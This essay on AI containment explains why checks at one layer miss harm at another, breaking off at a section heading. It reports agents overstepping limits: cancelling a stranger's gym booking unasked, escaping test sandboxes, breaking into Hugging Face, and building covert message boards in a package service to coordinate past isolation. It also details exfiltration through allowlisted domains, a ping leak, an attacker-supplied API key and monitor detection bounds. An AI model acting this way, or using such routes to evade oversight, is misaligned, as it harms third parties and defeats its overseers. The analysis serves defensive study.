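# When AI containment is enforced at a different layer from where harm occurs

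## Layers, boundaries and where harm happens

In AI safety, containment means limiting from outside what an AI system can reach, such as which files it can open, which computers it can contact and who can copy the trained model. Each measure works at one layer of a computer system, but the damage its builders worry about may happen at another. For example, a firewall can work correctly while an AI system behind it sends a valid request that makes somebody lose money or a place in a gym class.

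The gym class comes from a story that the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) published on 10 August 2026. A man whom the ABC called Andrew asked OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI model carry out tasks for its user, to book him into popular classes. The model he used was Anthropic's Claude. According to *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, The Next Web's detailed retelling, the software soon found that it could book months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and asked whether it could move him to the top. It answered that it had already cancelled the first person's reservation as a test, and that he was now third. "The API has zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations," it wrote.

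Andrew told it to reverse the change, but it could not. The booking service checked identity when somebody made a reservation or joined a waiting list, and refused any attempt to do either for another user with a "403 Forbidden" error. Only the cancel function lacked this check. The checks on the other functions therefore stopped the AI from undoing the cancellation, and the stranger could return only by rejoining at the back of the queue.

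Accounts differ on whether the cancellation came before or after Andrew asked for anything of the kind. The ABC's version, as The Next Web reports it, puts it before, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts it after. A short public notice from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, describes the removal as an unintended way of achieving what he had requested, one that he "didn't explicitly approve" (ASD, 2026). The evidence is also thin. Information Age reports that many readers doubted Andrew because he works for a company that sells AI products, and the booking company told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters. Still, the mechanism is plausible, since a missing ownership check is a common defect in web software.

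### The parts involved

OpenClaw with Claude inside it is an agent. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a paper on that summer's security incidents, describes an agent as an AI model coupled to a loop that observes, plans, calls tools, records the results and repeats. The model itself only produces text. When that text is a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with particular values, the surrounding program runs the function.

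Many tools contact an outside service through its API (application programming interface), the set of requests that the service accepts from other software. The gym's API included createReservation, joinWaitlist and cancelReservation. An agent usually sends a credential with each request, such as a password, key or token, which the service accepts as proof of authority. The refusals in Andrew's case imply that the booking service could identify the account making the requests.

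A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a container or a virtual machine, in which code runs with restricted access to everything else. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces many of these restrictions because programs have to go through it to open a file or a network connection. An egress allowlist is a list of the outside addresses a sandboxed system may send traffic to. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes such a sandbox for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent can change files only in its working directory, and it can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that restricts which domains the agent can connect to.

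One reason for such isolation is prompt injection: text placed in what a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. A web page might contain a line telling any visiting agent to forward its user's passwords. Conventional programs exchange messages without this danger, as *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out, whereas a paragraph of ordinary language can reprogram the agent that receives it. Anthropic writes that with its sandbox "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". For files and servers beyond the boundary that is a fair description of a sandbox that works. It does not cover what the agent can do by permitted means. If an agent holds a booking credential and the gym's site is on its allowlist, an injected instruction to cancel a class needs nothing from beyond the boundary. (Nobody injected anything in Andrew's case. The agent got there with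 an ordinary request.)

### One cancellation, layer by layer

A layer is a level at which people can describe and control a system. The kernel, the network, the application, the organisation and the physical process are all layers. A single event has a different description at each layer. The messages Andrew shared do not include the raw traffic, but a cancellation through an ordinary web service goes roughly as follows.

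The process starts with a request in English. Andrew wanted a place in the class, but he didn't say that the agent shouldn't take it from a stranger, which a human assistant would have assumed. The model then combines the request with what it has learned about the API and decides on a step. The harm is visible at this level, since the agent's own message named both the missing check and the person it had removed. But nothing outside the model checks a decision made inside it, so only the model's judgement can prevent the harm here.

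The decision becomes a tool call. With a purpose-built booking tool, the call might consist of the name cancelReservation and the identifier of one reservation. A program that reviews tool calls can read both, but the identifier is a string of characters that may not show whose reservation it is. A general tool, such as a command line, can reveal even less. The agent writes a short script, and the reviewing program has only a record that a script ran. *ActPlane* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules for agents through the operating system, notes that checks at this level cover the request to a tool but miss what the tool does while running.

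To send the request, the tool has to ask the kernel for a connection and then write bytes to it. Both steps are system calls, which *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes as the well-defined interface between programs and hardware. The kernel has a record of the process, the address and the number of bytes. *AgenticOS* (2026) describes system calls such as open, write and connect as "neutral in isolation". In the gym case, for example, the tool makes the same calls whether it cancels Andrew's own class or a stranger's. In an example from *AgentKernel* (2026), an agent may write a file because it reasoned soundly or because someone planted a false entry in its memory, and the two writes are identical at the system-call boundary.

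The bytes leave the machine as network packets. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so equipment along the way can record little beyond addresses, sizes and times. An egress proxy can also see the site's hostname. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in proxy allows or blocks requests by hostname and does not inspect the encrypted content. Docker, the container software company, says the network filter in its agent sandboxes does not inspect content either. The gym's hostname would have to be on the proxy's list of allowed sites for the agent to book anything.

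At the far end, the booking service decrypts the request and becomes the first program to have both facts that matter, which are the account that is calling and the owner of the reservation. The service refused createReservation and joinWaitlist calls from anyone acting for somebody else, but it made no such check for cancelReservation and passed the change to its database. The database then deleted or altered one record, and everybody behind the stranger moved up a place. The database had received a well-formed instruction from its usual client, the booking application, of the sort it carries out whenever a customer drops a class.

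### Enforcement points and points of harm

An enforcement point is a place where a system checks a rule and can stop an action. The kernel, the proxy and the code that returns a 403 are all enforcement points. The point of harm is where the damage occurs, in this case the stranger's entry on the waiting list. A layer mismatch occurs when the enforcement point cannot see, or cannot stop, the action that causes the damage. Even if Andrew had run his agent in a flawless sandbox with a strict allowlist, the cancellation would still have gone through, because both controls would have checked only the connection to the site, which was approved. To prevent the harm, a control would have to distinguish a stranger's reservation from Andrew's, cover every route to the cancellation and act before the record changed.

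*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a closely related gap, between the level at which people state a security policy and the level at which a system can enforce it. In its example, the operating system can control which files a web browser may write, while the browser controls which cookies (small pieces of data that sites use to recognise visitors) go to which site. The operating system could not control where cookies go, because cookies have no meaning at its level. Conventional computing handles this by giving each layer rules in its own terms. The paper argues that agents have no such intermediate layers and turn a broad instruction directly into low-level actions.

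The gym case only partly fits that argument. A suitable layer did exist, since the booking API enforced the right rule for two of the three functions, but it belonged to another company. However strictly Andrew controlled his own machine, he could not change the API, which was the only place with a record of which reservation was his and which was a stranger's.

### Three failures under one name

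The gym story appeared during a run of disclosures about AI models escaping test environments, and reporters covered them together. Dellinger (2026), in *An AI Hacked Into a Gym to Secure a Spot*, discussed it alongside laboratory models that "break out of contained environments". Axios attributed both to the same persistence when facing a barrier. The Next Web called the gym incident "the same failure, shrunk to one person's Friday morning". The comparison is reasonable as a description of how the models behaved, but it treats three different problems with the boundaries as one.

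Some containment boundaries fail. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models being tested for hacking ability had exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied their isolated test environment with code packages, reached the internet, and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data.

Other boundaries are missing or misconfigured without their owners knowing. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), says that in six of them Claude models had reached the internet and gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompt had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company whose test environment it was using. Anthropic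 itself contrasts this with OpenAI's case, saying that its own models left by "an open path". A week later, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had confirmed a similar incident, in which Irregular had inadvertently given a model internet access. Testing the connection beforehand would have exposed the fault in either case. Nothing in the network itself could have distinguished authorised targets from unauthorised ones because, as *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* observes, being able to reach a machine does not show that anyone has authorised an attack on it.

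Harm can also occur without a boundary being breached. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group that publishes security guidance, sets the gym incident apart for this reason, writing that the agent "never escaped anything". The agent's authority specified which function it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI adds that no isolation boundary would have stopped it. That is true only if the agent must have access to the gym's site, since blocking the site would have prevented the cancellation, but also every booking.

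From the booking company's side, the gym case also belongs with the missing boundaries, because the company left out a check and its engineers have an ordinary access-control bug to fix. The classification depends on which boundary is in question, and one can test this by asking whether a perfect version of that boundary would have prevented the harm. A perfectly sealed test network would have kept OpenAI's models away from Hugging Face and Anthropic's away from the three organisations. A perfect sandbox around Andrew's agent, with the gym's site on its allowlist, would not have prevented the harm to the stranger.

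Real incidents can mix these failures. During the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's models also used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services. A broken boundary let the models out, but a login check works as designed when it accepts a valid credential. Patching the flaw in the package software would not help that check distinguish an owner from an intruder.

### Planning for a model that does not cooperate

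Commentators on the gym case placed the fault at different layers. Niusha Shafiabady, a computer scientist at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age it was a "textbook alignment failure", meaning that the agent's methods departed from what its user wanted. Schneier (2026) concluded in *AI Genie in the Wild* that agents will find whatever vulnerabilities exist and that defences must improve very fast. The security researcher Florian Roth blamed the request, because Andrew had asked for something that no legitimate feature offered. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said the latest models from the top laboratories usually refuse to behave like this.

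These diagnoses are compatible, but the remedies they suggest rest on different assumptions. Graham Barlow, a technology journalist quoted in The Next Web, now ends every prompt by telling the model to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before taking any irreversible step. This may well help and takes little effort, but it works only if the model complies.

AI control means planning without that assumption. Designers suppose that the model might work against them and ask whether the deployment would still be acceptably safe. They don't need to believe that any particular model is hostile. CoSAI takes a similar position in corporate security, advising companies to treat an agent as a potential insider threat, a label that describes the agent's access and abilities, whatever its intentions. Andrew's agent was, by every account, trying to get him into a class, but a hostile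 agent with the same access could have used the same call to empty the waiting list.

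## What a check at one layer can and cannot tell apart

Computer scientists studied programs that do damage by permitted means long before AI agents existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program and wants to stop the data from reaching the program's owner. Designers already knew how to stop a program from opening files without permission. Lampson asked what a program could still leak while obeying those rules, and noted that the customer would generally find no sign of the leak afterwards.

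Lampson sorted the leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places that the program can write to and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file. A file's open or closed state can also serve as storage. If a system prevents one program from writing to a file while another is reading it, a program can signal a 1 or a 0 by holding the file open or closing it, and a second program can detect the signal by trying to open the file for writing. Covert channels are effects that nobody intended for communication. For example, a program can vary how heavily it uses the machine while another program measures the slowdown. Legitimate channels are outputs that the program has to produce. Lampson's example is the bill, which must reach the service's owner and can carry data encoded in the amount.

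Lampson was concerned with leaks, but the gym cancellation has the same structure as the bill. The customer cannot block the bill without giving up the service, and a bill with stolen data in it is still a valid bill. A strict format would reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. To remove it, Lampson proposed that the customer calculate the bill from the owner's published prices, so that the program cannot influence the amount. This works because the customer has the facts that determine the right amount, which someone inspecting the envelope would lack.

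Forbidding the program to call any other program would also prevent leaks, but Lampson considered this "quite impractical". The alternative was to list every channel and block each one, and he doubted that anyone could list them rigorously in even a moderately complex system. The Hugging Face intrusion in 2026 included what Lampson would call a storage channel. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes, but according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, they could all write to the service that supplied their code packages, and they used it to communicate with one another.

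### Work that a lower layer cannot finish

Lampson's customer can check the bill because he knows what it is for. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) generalize this, arguing that engineers can build some functions completely and correctly only with knowledge that the application has. Their main example is a program that copies a file between two computers. The disk may return wrong data, software may garble the file in memory, the network may lose part of it, or either machine may crash. A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of these dangers, so the program would still have to read the finished copy back from the disk and compare its checksum, a short number calculated from the contents, with the original's.

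At M.I.T., the gateways between local networks verified a checksum each time a packet travelled from one gateway to the next, and programmers assumed that this made the whole transfer reliable. But one gateway had a fault that swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes while it copied data between its own buffers. The checksums worked as intended, but they didn't cover this copying, so they missed the errors. The fault corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare the files with old printouts by hand.

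Repeated requests are a closer parallel to an agent's actions. A network can recognise a duplicate packet and drop it. But if an application gets no answer and sends its request again, the network has two different messages to deliver. Only the application can tell that the second is a repeat, and in a payment system, a customer could be charged twice if it doesn't.

Saltzer and his co-authors called their principle a guideline, not an absolute rule. Simple checks at a low level can still make failures rarer, and the paper suggests encrypting all network traffic as one more barrier against a program that deliberately leaks data. An egress allowlist helps in a similar way by blocking destinations that an agent never needs.

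### When harmful and harmless look the same

If a harmful action and a harmless one produce exactly the same record at some layer, a fixed rule that takes that record as its input must allow both or block both. A rule that decides at random blocks each with the same probability, so it can't distinguish them either. The same limit applies to a more capable AI model that reads the same record.

*SwarmReconGuard* (2026), a paper on groups of agents that jointly explore a system through innocent-looking requests, lists three options for a defender when the records match exactly: disclose less to everybody, accept some leakage, or bring in new context, such as stronger proof of authorization.

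More often the records overlap without matching. Let P be the probability distribution of the records that harmless actions produce, and Q the distribution for harmful ones. Any detector amounts to a set A of records that trigger an alarm. Its false-alarm rate is P(A), the share of harmless actions that fall in the set, and its detection rate is Q(A), the share of harmful ones. The total variation distance between P and Q, written TV(P, Q), is the largest gap between the two probabilities that any choice of set can produce. It follows directly that

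detection rate − false-alarm rate = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q).

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no record could come from both. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a paper on monitoring self-improving agents, applies the bound to everything the monitor receives, including any reference records. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, proves an equivalent bound and shows that a detector can reach it by blocking every record that is more likely to come from a harmful action than from a harmless one.

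Discarding information never increases the distance between the distributions of harmful and harmless requests. Suppose a proxy keeps only the hostname from each request. Any set of hostnames corresponds to the set of all full requests addressed to those hosts, and the two sets have the same probabilities. A detector that uses full requests can therefore find any gap that a detector using hostnames can find. The reverse is not always true, because a set of full requests may separate harmful from harmless where no set of hostnames does.

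A check at a higher layer does not always have better information. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) compares the information available to a guard, which reads each tool call before it runs, with that available to a sandbox.

| Action | Available to the guard | Available to the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | the path given in the call | the file that the path actually leads to |
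| Write a file | the path given in the call | which locations are open to writing |
| Send data to a service | the service's name and the data | the network destination |
| Run a shell command | the text of the command | the files and network access it can use |

When an agent sends data, the guard has more useful information than the sandbox, because an approved destination can still receive data that should not be sent there. For files, the sandbox can have the advantage, because a harmless-looking path may be an alias for a protected file, and this becomes apparent only when the operating system follows the path. Since each has information the other lacks, a check that uses both records may distinguish cases that look identical in either one alone.

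### A million uploads

In an invented example, a company's agents upload one million files a month to a storage site that its network allows, and 100 of these uploads are thefts that send the file to a thief's account on the same site. A network monitor records the size, time and destination of each upload. Thefts are somewhat larger and happen more often at night, so the total variation distance between the records of thefts and those of legitimate uploads is 0.2.

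If the company accepts false alarms on 1% of its legitimate uploads, the detection rate can be at most 1% plus 20%, or 21%, so the monitor will catch at most 21 of the 100 thefts. The 999,900 legitimate uploads will produce about 10,000 false alarms, so at best about one alarm in 480 will be real. To catch 90 thefts, the company would have to accept false alarms on at least 70% of its legitimate uploads, or about 700,000 a month.

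Now suppose the check can also read whose account receives the file. Suppose too that 95 of the thefts go to accounts outside the company, and so does one legitimate upload in 10,000, perhaps because a supplier needs a drawing. Blocking every upload to an outside account stops those 95 thefts and causes about 100 false alarms. The distance is now at least 0.9499, although the uploads and the thieves have not changed. The other five thefts go to company accounts that the thieves have taken over, so the recipient's identity does not reveal them.

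This calculation treats the thieves' habits as fixed. If they learn how the network monitor works, they can send small files during office hours, and the monitor's distance will fall towards zero. Disguising the recipient is harder, because the thieves have to be able to collect the file. A check is more robust when it uses a fact the harm depends on rather than one that tends to accompany the harm.

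The bound is an upper limit, and real monitors can fall far below it. Xu asked nine language models to judge sessions in which an assistant serving many customers gave one customer a personal detail that might belong to someone else. When the wrong detail was as plausible as the right one, the distance was 0 and the models scored at chance, the best any monitor could do. When the wrong detail was of an obviously wrong type, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address, the distance was 1. A 20-line program scored 100% on these cases, while the models averaged 60.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

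Most of this shortfall came from the instructions. When Xu told the models to check whether the value was the right kind for the field, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. In a related test, six models averaged 68.2% when given the customer's true stored value but not told to compare it with the answer. When they were also told to compare the two, all six scored 100%. The gym's cancel function had a similar defect, because the facts needed to check ownership were available but the function didn't compare them.

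### Policies that a monitor can enforce

The detectors described so far judge one record at a time, but many real ones keep track of what a program has already done. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it follows a program's steps and stops the program when the next step would break a rule. Such monitors include firewalls, security kernels and most other enforcement mechanisms in operating systems and hardware.

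Schneider proved that monitors that watch a program and end it when it is about to break a policy can enforce only safety properties, which are policies stating that some bad thing never happens. The monitor must be able to judge each run of the program without knowing about any other run. A violation must also occur at a definite point, after which nothing the program does could make the run acceptable. One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it to the second state, in which it ends the program if the program tries to send a message.

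A monitor that can stop a program still cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, it cannot guarantee that no user waits more than a certain number of seconds for a resource, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

Confinement is usually meant to control information flow, which isn't a safety property. Whether a secret has influenced a message depends partly on what the message would have been in another run with a different secret. The rule against sending after reading is therefore a stricter substitute. It prevents the leak but also blocks every harmless message once any file has been opened. An agent that answers email from a folder of documents could do almost nothing under such a rule.

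Carrying out a second run, which goes beyond Schneider's class, can recover some of the missing information. In Xu's experiments, accuracy reached 90.0% when the request was replayed with other customers' data changed and the monitor was given a rule for comparing the answers. Models that had to imagine the second run stayed at chance. Someone still had to choose which parts of the answers to compare. Comparing only the requested field missed 98.6% of leaks that appeared elsewhere in the response, while comparing everything flagged 75.7% of clean traffic, because harmless wording also varies between runs.

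### Harm that no algorithm can always predict

Even a check with all the relevant information may be unable to judge every case correctly. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) imagine a procedure that could determine whether running any program on a given input would harm people. For any program T, someone could write a new program that runs T and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if T eventually finishes, so the procedure could also determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can solve this problem, known as the halting problem, for all programs, so the imagined procedure cannot exist.

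The claim in the paper's title follows from this only if a superintelligent machine could run any program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk objected in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers want to know about a particular program, and can design it so that they can check it. They could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. This seems to me a correct reading of the theorem, which rules out a single procedure for every program but leaves open proofs about individual ones.

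*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) extends the argument to guards that read a language model's output before anyone uses it. The paper calls a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If the model can produce any finite string of text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether an output is forbidden. This is because an exact guard is itself such an algorithm. A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on all programs that would ever perform a harmful action is not. For an undecidable policy, every guard misjudges infinitely many outputs.

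Infinitely many errors may still be rare in practice. Amer and his co-authors show this with a simple construction. Take a finite set of outputs that makes up more than 99.9% of what the model produces, pass the permitted ones in that set, and block everything else. This guard never lets a forbidden output through, and it blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. The theorem therefore sets no minimum for the average error. (Nor does it apply to a model with a fixed maximum output length, for which an exact guard always exists in principle, though no general method can produce it from the length alone.)

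A low average error is less reassuring when an attacker chooses the outputs. Suppose, for illustration, that one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker who gets a forbidden output past the guard half the time, and that each success costs $1 million. The expected loss is at least $50 per use, even if the guard makes almost no mistakes with ordinary users.

No guard can always tell from a program's text whether the program will perform a harmful action. But if designers can list the harmful actions, a monitor that can observe and stop every action as the program runs only has to check whether the next one is on the list. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor is exact. It doesn't help when the harmful action is delivering a text whose meaning is dangerous, because the monitor must then judge the text before delivery, which raises the original problem again.

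### From a sentence to an enforceable rule

An exact monitor enforces whatever list it has, but the list may not express what people wanted. Instructions such as "do not share sensitive data" depend on context, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that formal policy languages cannot express words like "sensitive" or "harmful". Somebody has to translate the instruction into a rule about specific actions. A correct rule would lead to the same decisions as the instruction in every situation the system could reach, but nobody can check that directly because the instruction is ambiguous.

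This semantic gap existed before agents. Schneider wrote that operating-system concepts such as files and processes are coarse, so designers often have to settle for approximations. Agents widen the gap because their tasks keep changing. The developer of a single-purpose phone app can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. But an agent may book a class in the morning and edit a contract in the afternoon, so the right permissions depend on what its user has just asked for.

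### Routes around a well-informed check

Checks at the level where actions have the most meaning have the opposite weakness, because an agent can often reach the same effect by a route that avoids them. *AgentKernel* points out that a tool may pass an inspection of its arguments and then start other processes or open resources that it never declared. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off in monitoring. Software inside the application can record what an agent intends, but loses track of the agent after a single shell command. The kernel handles every file and connection, but has no information about their purpose. Kernel-level policy engines try to combine both kinds of information.

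*SafeClawBench* (2026) tested whether models agreed to an attack in their text and, separately, whether they damaged files, email, databases and other targets in a sandbox. Of 347 cases of damage, 291 were on tasks where the text had passed the check. The two tests used separate model calls with different prompts and tools, so this is not a failure rate for the text check. The result does mean that a harmless answer on a task is weak evidence that the agent will act harmlessly when it has tools.

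The remedy, which security engineers call complete mediation, is to check every request that crosses the boundary. This is hard because designers have to find all the routes. Schneider's rule against sending works only if its definition of "send" includes every way for the program to transmit data, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Claude Code once required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but let the network tool ping run without approval. A researcher showed that an injected instruction could use ping to leak secrets, because looking up a domain's address sends its name to an outside server. The package service in OpenAI's test environment was a similar gap, since it could make outside requests for the agents.

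A check therefore prevents a harm only if three conditions hold. The information available to the check must differ between harmful and harmless actions, and its rule must use that difference (visibility). Every route to the harm must pass through the check (coverage). The check must be able to act before the harm occurs (timing).

AgentSight shows that a system can do well on visibility and coverage but fail the condition on timing. It links an agent's exchanges with its model to the kernel's record of what the agent did, and a second language model analyses the result. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page led an agent to read a system file of user accounts and send it to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and the second model identified the attack with high confidence. But the record it analysed already included the transmission of the file. Zheng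 and colleagues built the system to observe rather than block, so this is not a design flaw, but a company that relied on it for containment would learn of the theft only after the file had been sent.

A check can run early enough to stop an action but before the agent has read the fact that determines whether the action is allowed. *The Agent Knew* (2026) compares two situations in which an agent has the same task and tools, but an action is permitted in one and forbidden in the other. Until the agent reads the fact that separates them, its context and the model's internal activity are identical in both, so no monitor can do better than chance at telling them apart, even with full access to the model's internal states. The paper's solution is to have the check look up the missing fact before allowing the action. For example, the check would look up who owns a gym reservation before letting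 the agent cancel it.

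## Network limits and data that leaves by permitted routes

An egress allowlist permits or blocks a connection before anyone knows what the connection will carry. According to Anthropic's documentation, a command in Claude Code's sandbox has no direct route to the network. On Linux, it runs in a separate network compartment with no outside connection, and on a Mac, the operating system blocks every connection except the one to a proxy. The command requests a site from the proxy by hostname, and the proxy checks that name against lists of allowed and denied domains. If the name passes, the proxy looks up its IP addresses. It refuses the connection if all of them are local, such as the address of the user's own machine, and otherwise opens the connection and relays encrypted data in both directions.

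The proxy does not read the encrypted content, so it makes the same decision whether a request downloads or uploads data, and regardless of whose credential the request carries. Anyone can open an account and store files on a site such as GitHub, so allowing its hostname permits access to both a software library that an agent needs and a thief's private storage. Docker and Anthropic both warn that allowing such a broad domain can let data leave. Anthropic adds that the proxy takes the hostname from the program making the request, so code in the sandbox may be able to name an allowed site and reach a different one.

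A proxy can read more if it decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again, but then the programs in the sandbox have to accept the proxy's certificate in place of the site's. Claude Code has an experimental setting that does this to swap placeholders for real passwords and keys, but it does not filter the content. The allowlist also applies only to shell commands. Claude's built-in tool for fetching web pages follows separate permission rules, so it may still reach a domain missing from the sandbox's list.

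### Files sent to somebody else's account

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes how files left Claude Cowork, the company's agent for general office work, through an approved domain. Cowork ran code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, with access to a folder the user chose. Its network allowlist included the address of Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to work. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file in the folder could contain hidden instructions and an API key for an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist, so by Anthropic's account the data was exfiltrated even though the sandbox worked perfectly.

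Cowork took the common precaution of keeping the user's own credentials outside the virtual machine, where Claude could not leak them, but the attacker had supplied a different one. The security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* in January 2026, two days after Cowork's release. In its demonstration, which used Claude Haiku, the stolen file was a loan estimate containing parts of social security numbers, and no step required human approval. PromptArmor also got files out with Claude Opus 4.5, which it considers harder to manipulate.

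The flaw predated Cowork. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, found it in Claude's chat product in October 2025 and described it in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. The default network setting was called "Package managers only", but the first address on its list was Anthropic's API. Anthropic closed his report within an hour as a model safety issue, then confirmed five days later that it should have accepted it. Anthropic had at first blamed the model for obeying such instructions, whereas Rehberger blamed the network configuration and suggested that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

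Anthropic's eventual fix for Cowork follows the same idea. Previously, neither end of the connection had enough information to stop the upload. The existing proxy handled traffic from one user's virtual machine but did not check whose key a request carried. Anthropic's servers could read the key, but the request looked like a customer storing a file in their own account. Anthropic therefore added a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts API traffic and passes only requests carrying the session token issued to the machine at setup. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material for the sender.

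The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine because that is where software can establish that a request came from this Cowork session. The token is also hard for an attacker to get around, since a file uploaded with it goes to the user's account, where the attacker can't collect it. However, an agent that gained full control of the virtual machine could perhaps tamper with the proxy. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork and writes that two of them, which are enforced from outside the virtual machine, would survive such a takeover.

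A company can also have the provider's server check each request's account against the network it came from. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes an option in which a customer's network proxy adds a header to each request, naming the organisations whose accounts may be used from that network. Anthropic's servers then block requests from any other account, including requests made with an API key. This would stop an upload to a stranger's account, but not to a colleague's account in an approved organisation.

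Anthropic had treated its allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now thinks of the list as a "capability grant", in which allowing a domain allows every function that anyone can reach there. Permission to contact Anthropic's API, for example, had included permission to upload files to any Anthropic account. A reviewer applying this principle would have to check whether each listed site lets visitors store data, send messages or make requests to other sites. The Cowork repair, a token check on Anthropic's API, covers only that domain. It would not stop uploads to GitHub if an administrator added GitHub to the list.

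### When the user delivers the attack

In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked for help running it in Claude Code. The text read like routine task instructions, but the setup steps included a request to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic then ran the same prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

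Claude usually resists instructions hidden in documents much better than this. According to Anthropic, attackers succeed against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts on a prompt injection benchmark, and in 5% to 6% of cases when they can adapt over 100 attempts. The benchmark and the exercise used different attacks, and the exercise repeated one prompt, so 24 out of 25 is not a general failure rate. But the gap fits Anthropic's explanation that its model-layer defences depend on the user's intent, and that a classifier had "nothing anomalous" to catch here because the user had entered the instruction.

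The request to send credentials to an outside address was in the prompt, so a more suspicious model could have stopped to ask about it. But there was no sign that the request came from anyone but the employee, and programmers sometimes have legitimate reasons to move credentials between machines. Anthropic compares Claude to a human contractor who receives the same script and runs it.

In the exercise, an allowlist limited to the addresses the task required would have blocked the transfer to the attacker's address, without any judgment about intent. Blocking Claude's access to the credentials file would also have worked. The allowlist was useless in Cowork because the stolen files went to the same place as the legitimate traffic. If the attacker in the exercise had used an account on an approved site, only the restriction on reading the file would have helped.

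These protections depend on configuration. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's current documentation. Even when it is on, commands can read credential files unless someone has blocked those files. In the ordinary interactive mode, Claude Code asks the user when a command needs a new domain, and an employee who had just agreed to run a colleague's prompt might well approve the request. A stricter setting refuses unlisted domains without asking.

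### A package service that became a message board

OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face in July 2026, but the incident grew out of training runs in May and a service they had permission to use. The agents worked in separate sandboxes, many without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most were supposed to remain isolated from one another. To install software, they contacted Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran on its own network and that could connect to the internet to fetch packages.

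On 12 May an agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents began finding such notes, and over time they added their own. OpenAI writes in its August 2026 technical report that it had given the agents shared credentials for fetching packages, and that the agents used them to build this message board "without exploiting a vulnerability".

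At this stage, containment was enforced at a different layer from where the harm occurred. The sandboxes blocked direct contact between agents, and Artifactory accepted requests from an authorized account, but no control checked whether a stored file was part of a software installation or a message to another agent. The agents also shared a credential, so the login could not show which of them had written the file.

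*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that tighter permissions would not have been enough, because agents could post messages with the minimal permissions needed to install packages, even though installing a package should mostly involve reading. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI removed the shared credential and rebuilt the service in early July, which wiped the message board, but on 8 July agents started a new one by writing messages into folder names.

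Agents could learn about each other before any of them left a message. JFrog's Artifactory keeps copies of packages that its users have fetched, and one agent noticed traces of other users there. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, Artifactory was not designed to hide one user's activity from another. Any service whose users share storage can become a channel between them, for the reason Lampson gave in 1973. A company that isolates its agents therefore has to examine what they share as well as the barriers between them.

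Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the main board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The figures are approximate because the three investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. Agents used the board to share what they discovered, including credentials and methods of reaching the internet. They also divided up the work and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the rest.

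### From messages to a break-in

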